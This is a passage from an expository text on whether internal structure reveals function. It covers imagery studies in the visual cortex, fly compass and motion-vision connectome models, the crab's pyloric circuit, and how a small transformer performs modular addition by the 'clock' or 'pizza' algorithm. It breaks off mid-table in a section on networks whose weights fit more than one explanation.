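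Activity in the visual cortex while people imagine something would not be enough to show that they are using a picture. Association for Psychological Science's *Do We Need To Study The Brain To Understand The Mind?* points out that even this area isn't dedicated to one process. In 1995, Kosslyn and colleagues tested a more specific prediction by scanning people as they pictured objects at different sizes with their eyes closed. Larger images shifted the activity along the visual cortex's map of the visual field in the same direction as larger visible objects do.

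This experiment meets Coltheart's requirement, because activity in the same place for every size would have counted against the picture view. But it doesn't rule out the propositional view, because a person might represent the object as a list of statements, and thinking of something large might send signals back to the part of the map that usually responds to large things.

In a 1999 study, Kosslyn's group tested whether activity in the early visual cortex contributes to imagery. People memorized four sets of stripes, then closed their eyes and compared the stripes in two of the sets, for example by length. Before some of the trials, the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the back of the head to disrupt the early visual cortex. People responded more slowly after these pulses than after pulses aimed away from the brain. The disruption also slowed them when they could see the stripes.

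This is better evidence than a scan, because the researchers intervened on the area. However, they tested only a few people, and the pulses may have affected nearby areas. Even if the early visual cortex is necessary for the task, it might contribute something other than a picture. The size experiment is better evidence on that question. Together, the two experiments make a picture-like representation more likely, at least for tasks that require inspecting fine visual details.

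The evidence from patients is mixed. In 1992 Martha Farah and colleagues studied a woman before and after surgeons removed the visual cortex on one side of her brain. After the operation, the largest images she could form were narrower but no shorter, as we would expect if she had lost half of the map. But other patients report vivid imagery, and do well on imagery tests, after damage to the early visual cortex has left them blind. Stefano Zago and colleagues described one such patient in 2010.

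If all imagery depended on the early visual cortex, these blind patients should not be able to imagine things so well. Some may have had enough undamaged tissue to form images, and people can answer some imagery questions from general knowledge, such as whether a grapefruit is larger than an orange, without picturing anything. But these explanations probably don't cover every case, so the early visual cortex probably isn't necessary for all imagery.

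Reviews of the scanning studies also disagree. Kosslyn and William Thompson concluded in 2003 that activity in the early visual cortex was more likely when a task required high-resolution details. Joel Pearson's 2019 review described imagery as running the visual system roughly in reverse, with signals travelling from frontal areas back towards the early visual cortex. In 2021, Alfredo Spagna and colleagues combined the results of several dozen fMRI studies and found consistent activity in part of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, and in frontal and parietal areas, but not in the early visual cortex. This counts against the idea that people always form images in the early visual cortex, though other visual areas also contain maps, usually coarser ones.

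Research on aphantasia, the lack of voluntary visual imagery, gives another reason to separate the experience of an image from the representation behind it. Roughly one person in a hundred reports having no such imagery, yet many of them can do mental rotation tasks. In 2024 Lachlan Kay and colleagues found that people with aphantasia were slower but more accurate than others at rotating figures. Success at mental rotation is therefore poor evidence that someone is experiencing a picture, although they might still be using a picture-like representation without being aware of it.

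In 2025 Shuai Chang and colleagues reported that they could tell from activity in the early visual cortex which pattern people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. In people with typical imagery, this activity was similar enough to the activity from seeing the patterns that a program trained on one could identify patterns from the other. This didn't work for people with aphantasia. Their early visual cortex seems to contain information about the pattern in a different form, and the experiment doesn't show whether they use that information.

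A stronger test would disrupt one small part of the map and check whether people lose detail only in the matching part of the image. Farah's patient comes closest, but she was only one person, and her surgery removed far more than a small part of the map.

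## What wiring diagrams predict in the fly and the crab

A brain scan averages over many thousands of neurons, so it can't show which cells connect to which. In the fruit fly *Drosophila*, researchers have traced the connections between neurons using electron microscope images of the whole brain. The resulting map, a connectome, lists the neurons and the number of synapses between each pair. This is biology's closest equivalent to the transistor map of the 6502, although a neuron is much more complicated than a transistor.

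### The fly's compass

Flies keep track of which way they are facing, even in the dark. Theorists had worked out how neurons might do this decades before anyone found such a circuit in flies. They proposed the design, called a ring attractor, to explain cells in mammals that fire when the animal faces a particular direction.

*Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) explains that, in a ring of neurons each representing one heading, neurons with similar headings excite one another and neurons with dissimilar headings inhibit one another. A group of active neighbours therefore sustains its own activity and silences the rest of the ring, leaving a single peak of activity, or bump. The bump's position represents the heading and stays in place when the animal stops moving.

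The circuit needs two more sets of neurons to follow a turn. Each set copies the bump and sends it back to the ring shifted by one step. One set shifts it clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The two copies balance when the animal is still. During a turn, one set becomes more active and moves the bump in its direction.

Most of this model came before the wiring data. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported a bump of activity that moved round a doughnut-shaped part of the fly's brain as the fly turned. Two years later, *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* described how a second group of neurons, which carries signals about turning speed, moves the bump. The neurons' shapes had suggested this mechanism.

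Modellers assumed the rest. In *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion*, all the ring neurons inhibit one another, and the modellers set the excitation between neighbours to give the bump the right width. With a single bar in view, the model's bump was 82.7° wide and the fly's was 82.3°. This match isn't evidence that the fly has those connections, because the modellers tuned the excitation to produce it.

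The connectome provided a better test. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* reports that the same pattern of connections repeats all the way round the ring, as the model requires. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), a review, concludes that the activity and connectivity data together reveal the design with shifted copies. The connectome also added details that the simple model lacked. Part of the circuit lies in a handlebar-shaped structure, and two types of neuron connect only at its two ends. They may bridge what would otherwise be a break in the ring.

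The pattern of inhibition also matters. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, simulated the circuits of the fly and the locust, which have different inhibitory connections. Both can work as ring attractors, but the fly's responds faster to turns, while the locust's has extra connections that make it more tolerant of noise. Someone who knew only that both insects have a ring attractor would miss these differences.

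*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) tested how much the exact wiring matters by simulating 155 neurons of the fly's compass with 400 combinations of properties that the connectome doesn't record, such as the overall strength of excitation. The real wiring held a bump in 42% of them. Shuffling the connections of the neurons that respond to turning reduced this to 10%, shuffling the outputs of the main inhibitory neurons reduced it to 5%, and randomly rewiring the whole circuit reduced it to zero. Few arrangements of these neurons can hold a bump across so many combinations, so the wiring is good evidence that holding one is part of what the circuit does.

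That evidence is weaker when more of the unknown properties can vary separately. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) describes networks trained to remember a heading. The real wiring did better than 24 of 30 rewired versions in which each neuron kept its number of connections, which is not a clear advantage. Some heavily shuffled networks also learned to remember the heading, though they represented it on a distorted loop instead of a neat circle. Training probably let them make up for bad wiring in ways that Liu's six adjustable properties did not.

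Recordings, not the connectome, first showed that this circuit is a compass. The connectome helped establish how the compass works because theorists already had a specific design to check against it.

### Predicting how the fly sees motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took on the more ambitious task of predicting what individual types of neuron do. They simulated 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They took the number of synapses between neurons from the connectome. For most of the connections, they used genetic data to determine whether each one excites or inhibits.

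They didn't know how strong a synapse is or how quickly each neuron responds. To keep the problem manageable, they assumed that all neurons of one type share these properties. That left 734 unknown numbers:

- a response time and a resting voltage for each of 65 units (one cell type counts twice, because its two parts behave separately), which makes 130
- a synapse strength for each of the 604 connections between types

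A network of this size with no wiring data would have more than two billion.

The researchers set the 734 numbers by training the network to estimate motion in clips from an animated film, without using any recordings from neurons. They trained 50 models this way, which ended up with different settings, and compared the ten that performed best on the task with the results of 26 earlier studies.

Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Experiments had established which change 32 cell types respond to, and the median response across the models was correct for all 32. The models also identified the two known families of motion detectors, T4 and T5, and correctly predicted that the cells feeding into them have no preferred direction of motion. They made some mistakes, such as in how a cell type called Tm4 responds to small flashes.

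Comparison models help show where this success came from. A network with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the brightness preferences well, so the training contributed little to that result. But this network did poorly on the direction of motion. The researchers also trained networks with part of the wiring data withheld. Networks given only which cell types connect, and not which individual cells, predicted activity poorly. Networks given the connections between individual cells, but not the number of synapses, predicted which cells detect motion but not which direction each one prefers.

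All of these comparisons used at least some wiring data. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained ordinary image-processing networks on the same task, but their units don't correspond to particular fly neurons, so these networks can't predict what any given neuron does.

### Two mechanisms from one connectome

Even with the full wiring and the same training, the 50 models made different predictions about some cells. In one group of models, a type of motion detector called T4c preferred upward motion, which is correct. In a second group it preferred downward motion, and in a third it had no preference. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. A network that always predicts no motion scores 5.77, as Liu notes. The first group improved on that by 0.473 and the second by 0.454, so performance on the task barely distinguished the correct preference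 from its opposite.

The two answers come from different mechanisms in the same wiring. A T4c cell receives excitation from the centre of its patch of the visual scene and inhibition from Mi4 and Mi9 cells on either side. In the correct models, Mi4 responds to light getting brighter. A bright edge moving upwards reaches the centre first, so T4c responds before the inhibition from above arrives. An edge moving downwards triggers the inhibition first, which cancels the excitation. In the models where T4c prefers downward motion, Mi4 and Mi9 have swapped preferences, so Mi9 responds to brightening and the inhibition comes from below.

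Measuring one of these cell types is enough to choose between the mechanisms. The models in which T4c prefers upward motion also have the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. The connectome alone did not determine any of the three preferences, but it linked them so closely that a recording from one cell type is enough to infer the other two.

Later tests suggest that the models are less like the fly than the original comparison implied. Flies turn when they see a certain stationary pattern of repeating light gradients, as if it were moving, and they turn much less if experimenters silence T4 and T5. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would show this illusion. Only three showed it for each of the pattern's two versions, and none showed it for both. The models may fail because their training rewarded an output of no motion when nothing moved, but Dhawan's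 experiments don't establish that.

Dhawan also looked for a small set of cell types sufficient for the normal responses of T4 and T5. The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 models, and the sets differed between models. A claim about which parts produce motion detection could therefore depend on which model a researcher studied. Choosing the models that do the task best doesn't reliably solve this problem. Lappalainen and colleagues found that models with better performance tended to have more realistic motion detectors, but Dhawan cites a 2026 study by Karaneen and colleagues, who retrained such models and found that similar performance doesn't reliably identify the realistic ones.

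### The crab's stomach

Fly connectomes are recent, but neuroscientists have known the main connections of one small circuit in crabs and lobsters for decades. The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls stomach movements. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron, called PD, LP and PY, fire bursts one after another in a repeating cycle.

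Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the properties of the neurons and synapses must be set to produce this rhythm. They simplified the circuit to three model cells joined by seven synapses. They then took five versions of the first cell, five of the second and six of the third, and combined them with 135,000 sets of synapse strengths:

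5 × 5 × 6 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits

In about 4 million of these circuits (20%), the cells fired in roughly the right order. About 450,000 (2.2%) also matched the timing of the rhythm in real animals. The matching circuits varied widely, and some with almost indistinguishable rhythms had very different synapse strengths and different amounts of the currents that make each cell fire.

*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a more recent study, found much the same with a different model. A set of model circuits all produced one version of the rhythm, but 7 of their 15 adjustable properties took values across more than 94% of the allowed range. Real crabs vary too, though probably less. In 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder measured three potassium currents in the same identified neuron in different crabs and found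 two- to fourfold differences.

Someone who knew the wiring and picked one of Prinz and colleagues' combinations at random would have had about a 1 in 45 chance of getting the normal rhythm, so the wiring is a poor guide to what the circuit does. Knowing the rhythm as well would still not have been enough to work out the properties of the cells.

The second failure matters less if we only want to know which cells set the pace and which ones delay the others, because several of these circuits may share one functional organization despite their different currents. But *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing circuits that look identical, for example by injecting current, can reveal how they differ, so two circuits with the same normal rhythm could still behave differently under stress.

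Conversely, one circuit can produce several rhythms. In 1986 Robert Flamm and Ronald Harris-Warrick isolated the ganglion of a spiny lobster from the rest of its nervous system and applied dopamine, serotonin and octopamine, chemicals that nervous systems use to adjust their own activity. Each produced a different pattern of firing from the pyloric neurons. The chemicals change how strongly existing synapses act and how readily the cells fire, without requiring new connections, so a wiring diagram of the ganglion would look the same under all three.

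### What a connectome leaves out

The crab's circuit shows that a list of connections is not enough, because even a complete list omits how strong the synapses are, how each cell responds to its inputs, and which chemicals are acting on the circuit at the time.

Researchers usually estimate the strength of a connection by counting its synapses. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that ten synapses between two neurons are exactly twice as strong as five between neurons of the same two types. They also tested how much strength matters, using small artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. They gave a second network the same connections as the first, trained it on the same task, and compared the activity of matching units. The typical correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80%. When the second network was also given rough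 estimates of the first's connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 in both cases. Wiring is more informative in real brains than in a dense network because real brains have few of their possible connections.

The properties of the cells may matter even more. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* reports simulations in which the crab's rhythm withstood changes to its synapses better than changes to the currents within its cells. A connectome gives some information about the synapses, through synapse counts, but very little about those currents.

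Connectomes also tend to miss electrical synapses, where current flows directly from one cell to another. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulation of a fly's nervous system in a virtual body, with no training or fitting. The simulation reproduced some known behaviour, and the researchers traced its failures to the absence of an electrical synapse and of the ongoing activity that a living brain has before a stimulus. They also note that in the worm *C. elegans*, signals don't spread between neurons as expected from the anatomy.

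A missing measurement can reverse a conclusion about wiring. Liu modelled the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate smells with reward or punishment. Neurons called Kenyon cells represent the smell and connect to output neurons. When Liu tuned the model separately for each wiring, the real connections performed 9 percentage points better than a version with the Kenyon cells' identities shuffled. But one class of Kenyon cell is especially excitable, which suggests that it makes up more than its 18% share of the active cells. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with this, the shuffled wiring performed 9 points better than the real one.

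Imaging in living flies puts the true share at about 44%. Near that share, the model with the real wiring reached the required level of learning in only 1 of 120 settings. Flies do learn about smells, so the model probably lacks something important. Liu's other main finding about the mushroom body is that learning works better when reward and punishment signals reach separate sets of output neurons. This held under every method of tuning.

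The wiring data also contain errors. Yad and Nabila compared nine versions of the compass circuit, from four flies. Detecting one fly's synapses with different software changed the measured wiring about 80% as much as switching to the most similar other fly. They then trained a network on each fly's wiring to remember a heading. The networks were accurate to within 2°, but changing every connection strength by 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28°.

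Such a memory is fragile because small errors compound. If a circuit multiplies a stored value by exactly 1 at each step, the value never changes. Multiplying by 0.99 instead leaves only 67% of the value after 40 steps, and multiplying by 1.01 increases it by 49%. Yad and Nabila's imaging data show that the real compass drifts only gradually in the dark, so flies probably have some way of keeping it stable that these networks lack.

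### How many recordings are enough

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how far recordings can make up for information missing from a wiring diagram. They built an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for a brain, and a "student" network with the same connections and connection strengths but unknown cell properties. After they adjusted the student's cells until its output matched the teacher's, the activity inside the two networks often remained quite different.

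Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons usually fixed this. Once the student matched those neurons, it also predicted the unrecorded ones. Without the connectome, a student could match the recorded neurons and still be wrong about the rest. The number of recordings needed depended mainly on how many independent patterns made up the network's activity, and much less on how many neurons it had. A large circuit may therefore need only a few recordings if the activity of its neurons mostly rises and falls together. The theory can also help researchers choose the most useful neurons to record.

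No fixed number of recordings is enough for every circuit. In the models of the fly's motion detectors, knowing the direction preference of one cell type was enough to determine those of two others, but only because the models assumed that all cells of a type are alike. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student networks also had perfect wiring and the right equations for their neurons, which no model of a real brain has, and that could make a large difference. When Yad and Nabila moved their networks to the wiring of another fly and readjusted about 30 properties of the cell types, the median error was still 57°, compared with 90° for guessing. They had adjusted these properties to improve the networks' memory for heading rather than to match recordings, so we don't know how much recordings would have helped.

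Recordings can also predict activity without any wiring data, but they have to cover many more neurons. Arani (2019), in *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, found that one can reconstruct an artificial network by recording enough of its units at the same time, and that this may take considerably fewer than all of them. Many separate recordings from small random groups of units also worked surprisingly well. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a model that was trained on 900 minutes of activity from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and could predict how neurons would respond to new videos. Such a model may be very accurate but reveal little about how the mouse's circuit works, because its internal connections need not resemble those of the mouse.

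For some questions, the most useful measurement may be of a population of neurons rather than of one neuron's activity. Liu examined 52 pairs, each matching a claim about fly wiring with an unmeasured property, and asked whether measuring the property could reverse the claim. It could in only two pairs, both involving the share of Kenyon cells that are active. In the other 50 pairs, measuring the property might have changed the size of an effect but not its direction.

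Researchers knew what the compass and the motion pathway were for before they used the wiring. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, started instead from the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system and predicted that these cells help the fly see shapes by responding to the orientation of edges. Recording from the cells while a fly looks at tilted bars would test the prediction, and would be a better check than the compass or the motion pathway on how much wiring can reveal about an unfamiliar circuit.

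## Reading an algorithm from the weights of a network that adds

A connectome leaves out the strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells, but anyone who trains an artificial network knows both exactly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used this information to work out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. Their network became the standard example of recovering an algorithm from trained weights, although researchers still disagree about how to describe the algorithm.

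Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Hours on a clock add the same way, modulo 12. The network takes two numbers and an equals sign as input. It looks up an embedding of 128 values for each, passes the embeddings through one attention layer and one layer of 512 units, then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

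The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It had memorized these after about 1,400 passes, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes, when it began to get nearly all of them right. This delayed improvement is the "grokking" of the paper's title. Memorized answers don't help with new pairs, so the network must have learned some general procedure, but its behaviour alone doesn't show which one. A network that added the numbers in the ordinary way and subtracted 113 from any total of 113 or more would give the same answers.

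### Adding by going round a circle

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. The steps are easier to follow modulo 7, with a = 3 and b = 5.

1. Store each number as a cosine and a sine, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). Here p is the modulus and k, the frequency, is a whole number. The two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle. With k = 1, the number 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97).
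2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives (0.62, 0.78), the point for the sum.
3. Score each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The first identity, with a minus sign changed, gives this score from the point for the sum and the point for c.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
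|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The score is highest at c = 1, which is correct because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. No step subtracts 7, because going past the top of the circle has the same effect.

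One frequency is enough to find the right answer, but a second increases that answer's lead over the runners-up from 0.38 to 1.60. The second frequency matters more with 113 candidates. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35. The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### What the weights showed

A Fourier transform breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. For a list of 113 numbers, there are 56 frequencies to consider. When the researchers applied the transform to the embedding table, only six of the 56 had any noticeable strength. They then applied it to the output weights, which turn the activity of the 512 units into scores, and found five frequencies, all among those six. Waves at these five frequencies reproduce the output weights with an error of less than 0.55% of their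 overall size.

If the five frequencies in the output weights had been chosen at random, the chance that all five would be among the embedding's six is 6 / 3,819,816, or about 1 in 637,000. A network that had memorized its answers should spread its weights over many frequencies, and ordinary addition gives no reason to expect waves. So the weights are very strong evidence that the network uses circles in some way.

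They also show part of what happens in between. The attention layer has four heads, which do the same kind of calculation side by side with different weights. The equals sign is the same in every problem, so the raw attention score a head gives to a number depends only on that number, and one can calculate all 113 of a head's scores from the weights. Each head's scores follow a single wave, which accounts for 92% to 99% of their variation.

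Attention multiplies the information it moves by these proportions, so it can compute the products of waves that the identities in step 2 require. Two of the heads do this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two mainly make the embeddings larger. The 512 units presumably compute the products at the remaining three frequencies, but their behavior wasn't clear from the weights.

### What needed activations and ablation

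The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so Nanda and colleagues could run it on every one, which nobody can do with a brain. The output weights pick out ten patterns of activity among the units, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of five frequencies. If the proposed algorithm is right, the strength of each pattern should follow cos(2πk(a + b)/113) or the matching sine. That single term explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation in each pattern. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the more than 1.4 million final scores. For 433 of the 512 individual units, a formula built from waves at one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the unit's activity.

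The researchers then changed the network to test whether it depended on these patterns. They measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability results in a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the units' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten patterns | 5.27 |
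| Replace the activity of the 433 units with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores also clearly damaged performance, while removing any other frequency did no damage. But this edits the answer after the network computes it, so it shows which parts of the answer matter, not how the network reached them. The changes to the units are better evidence because they happen before the network produces the scores. Removing the ten patterns from the units made the network do worse than guessing, and keeping only those patterns made it do slightly better than before.

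The five frequencies also helped explain how the network learned. After about 1,400 passes, removing them from the scores for the training pairs began to harm performance more, long before the network got new pairs right. The network therefore spent thousands of passes building the general procedure while it still relied on memory. This is a useful check because the researchers had identified the frequencies in the finished network.

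Four more networks, trained from different random weights, gave similar results with three or four frequencies each, mostly different from the first network's. The particular frequencies are a matter of chance because, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each unit during training and the starting weights determine which one wins.

How easy the weights are to read also depends on training. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. The weights of these networks were not concentrated on a few frequencies. In the networks trained with half the units switched off, a sum of cosines still explained 86% to 89% of the variation in the final scores. Someone who looked only at the weights would probably have missed this pattern.

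### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second procedure. They called the first procedure the clock because it adds angles, as a clock hand does. The second, the pizza, finds the midpoint between the points representing the two numbers and works out the answer from the midpoint's direction.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint is at (−0.56, −0.27), at an angle of 205.7°. Doubling this angle gives 411.4°, equivalent to 51.4°, the position of 1 on the circle. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is on the opposite side of the centre, at 25.7°, which also doubles to 51.4°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle.

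The clock algorithm has to multiply, while the pizza algorithm can double an angle using only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Units that replace negative totals with zero produce absolute values easily, since if one unit receives x and another receives −x, their outputs sum to |x|.

The pizza has a weakness. When two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Its scores are the clock's scores multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, so they depend on the difference between the numbers as well as on their sum. These four pairs all add up to 1 modulo 7:

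| Pair | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The clock and the pizza procedures both start from the same circular embeddings and end with the same kind of output weights. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition in which these circles appeared. Finding the circles is very strong evidence against memorization, but it does little to show which of the two procedures the network uses.

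Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell them apart:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a score responds to a small change in the first number's embedding with how it responds to the same change in the second's. The pizza uses only the midpoint, so the responses should be the same. In the clock, the effect of moving one number depends on where the other one is, so they should usually differ.
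- **Distance irrelevance** takes the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference and divides it by the variation among all pairs. An ideal pizza would get 0, because pairs with the same difference all get the same score. A clock should be much closer to 1.

They applied both measures to a network with ordinary attention and to one whose attention always gave every token equal weight. The equal-weight network had a gradient symmetricity of 99.4% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, which fits the pizza algorithm. The ordinary network had 33.4% and 0.85, which fits the clock algorithm.

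An intervention supported this. When the researchers kept only one circle in the fixed network's embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every pair of numbers wrong when they differed by certain amounts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on how far apart the numbers were.

With one circle left, the pizza's formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed network's scores and the clock's formula explained 75%. The formulas are so similar that the clock's would explain about 80% of the variation even in a perfect pizza, so the 75% is not evidence for a clock. In the original network, the clock's formula explained 95% of the variation in the scores, which is more than a pure pizza would allow. Nanda and colleagues had therefore collected evidence against the pizza before anyone had described it.

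A network's design is also a clue to which procedure it learned. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the ordinary attention each network kept, and found that networks with little of it usually learned the pizza procedure and those with more learned the clock. Fixed attention can't multiply one number's embedding by the other's, so a network with fixed attention would need to form the products some other way. Knowing the design before training helps more to tell the procedures apart than seeing circles afterwards.

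Some of the structure in the weights does very little. The fixed network had six circles in its embeddings. Three of them gave 99.7% accuracy by themselves, and the other three gave only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the second set compensated for the pizza algorithm's weakness early in training and then became mostly unnecessary. The sixth frequency in the original network's embeddings, which its later layers hardly use, might also be left over from early training.

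### Whether they are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two ways of building the same, more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, a number between 0 and 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

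The theorem doesn't apply directly to 113, which is prime, but waves can narrow down an answer in a similar way. At frequency 14, candidates 8 apart get almost the same score, so this wave picks out a loose group. Waves at other frequencies pick out other groups, and the right answer is the one that belongs to all of them.

The researchers found that in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, the total input to most first-layer units is close to one wave in a plus one wave in b. Nanda and colleagues had described the units with more complicated formulas that include products of waves. The descriptions differ partly because Nanda and colleagues fitted the units' outputs, after the network had set negative totals to zero, and that step can itself introduce products.

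McCracken and colleagues also predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their networks roughly followed this pattern. This is good evidence for the general idea that networks narrow down an answer with a few waves. But their proof that units respond to these loose groups applies to any unit that responds in waves, so describing units by these groups adds little that an experiment could have refuted. The abstract algorithm also can't be used to predict which sums will be hard for a network, but the pizza algorithm can. Whether there is one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail an algorithm should include, much as the comparison of hungry humans and octopuses depended on how precisely hunger was described.

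Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock doesn't occur in its pure form in practice. They grouped the first-layer units by frequency and studied the inputs to each group together. A clock should arrange the sums in a ring, and a pizza should fill in a disc with midpoints. They found the disc in both of Zhong and colleagues' example networks, where two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Networks that received the two numbers through separate weights instead formed a doughnut shape, which needs four dimensions.

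They then trained hundreds of networks and compared which inputs the units responded to most. On a measure that is 0 when two sets of results have the same distribution, networks with fixed attention differed from those with ordinary attention by 0.03, and each differed from the networks with separate weights by at least 0.17.

This shows that the two designs have similar first layers, but not that the whole networks work the same way. The small difference was statistically significant, and the two designs differed much more on gradient symmetricity, by 0.78. Two networks could also start from the same disc but differ in how much they then remove the effect of the difference between the numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that networks with ordinary attention cover a wide range on both earlier measurements, and that a few of their units respond directly to the sum. The clock and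 the pizza are probably best understood as two ends of a range. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that some networks combine them.

The measurements are also less specific than they seemed, because a high distance irrelevance is good evidence against a pizza but weaker evidence for a clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with several different learning rules all had values between 0.976 and 0.990, which would make them clocks by the earlier standard. But those networks received the two numbers through separate weights, and the doughnut-shaped networks had high values too.

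### How much the mathematics helped

Nanda and colleagues knew what the network computed, which token stood for which number, and that a Fourier transform is the usual tool for repeating patterns, so, like the engineers who read the 6502, they had a good idea of what to look for. But one of them, Tom Lieberum, first noticed that the network's internals were surprisingly periodic, and Nanda then worked out what the periodic patterns were for, so they were not simply looking for an algorithm they had already chosen.

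Someone who didn't know the task might have found some of this. Zhong and colleagues displayed the circles by finding the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and that doesn't require knowing which number each embedding belongs to. The circles would suggest that the network did something cyclic. The person would still need some trigonometry to recognize products of cosines and sines as the addition of angles.

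Mathematical knowledge can also lead researchers towards the wrong algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the Fourier algorithm to other operations, such as combining two ways of reordering a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues (2024) found a different mechanism in networks trained to combine reorderings under the same conditions. Both groups knew the mathematics well, so that knowledge was not enough to determine which mechanism the networks used.

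McCracken and colleagues describe a similar experience. They expected networks to use the exact Chinese remainder theorem when the modulus has factors, and early results seemed to support this, because the networks preferred frequencies that divide the modulus. But many networks learned only one such frequency alongside others that didn't fit, so the researchers loosened the theorem to cover both kinds. This was reasonable, but the early results can't also count as a test of the looser version. The prediction about the number of frequencies is a better test.

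The pizza algorithm is the clearest case of an unexpected discovery. Zhong and colleagues found it because the network with fixed attention did not match two predictions of the clock algorithm. Knowing the mathematics let them state those predictions exactly and so notice that they failed.

Knowing how a network was built helped much less when the network didn't arrange numbers in a circle. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the rest may have been nearly circular, but others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues knew exactly what these networks computed and had all of their weights, but didn't analyze in detail how the networks add, leaving that for future work.

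## Networks and programs whose internals fit more than one explanation

Two neural networks can have different weights and still work in exactly the same way. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, which are units between the input and the output. The hidden units replace negative totals with zero, and the output is a weighted sum of their results. Here are three versions of this network, each given the inputs 3 and 1:

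| Version | Unit 1: input weights, then output weight | Unit 2: input weights, then output weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and −4, then 3 | 1 and 1, then 1 | 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10 |
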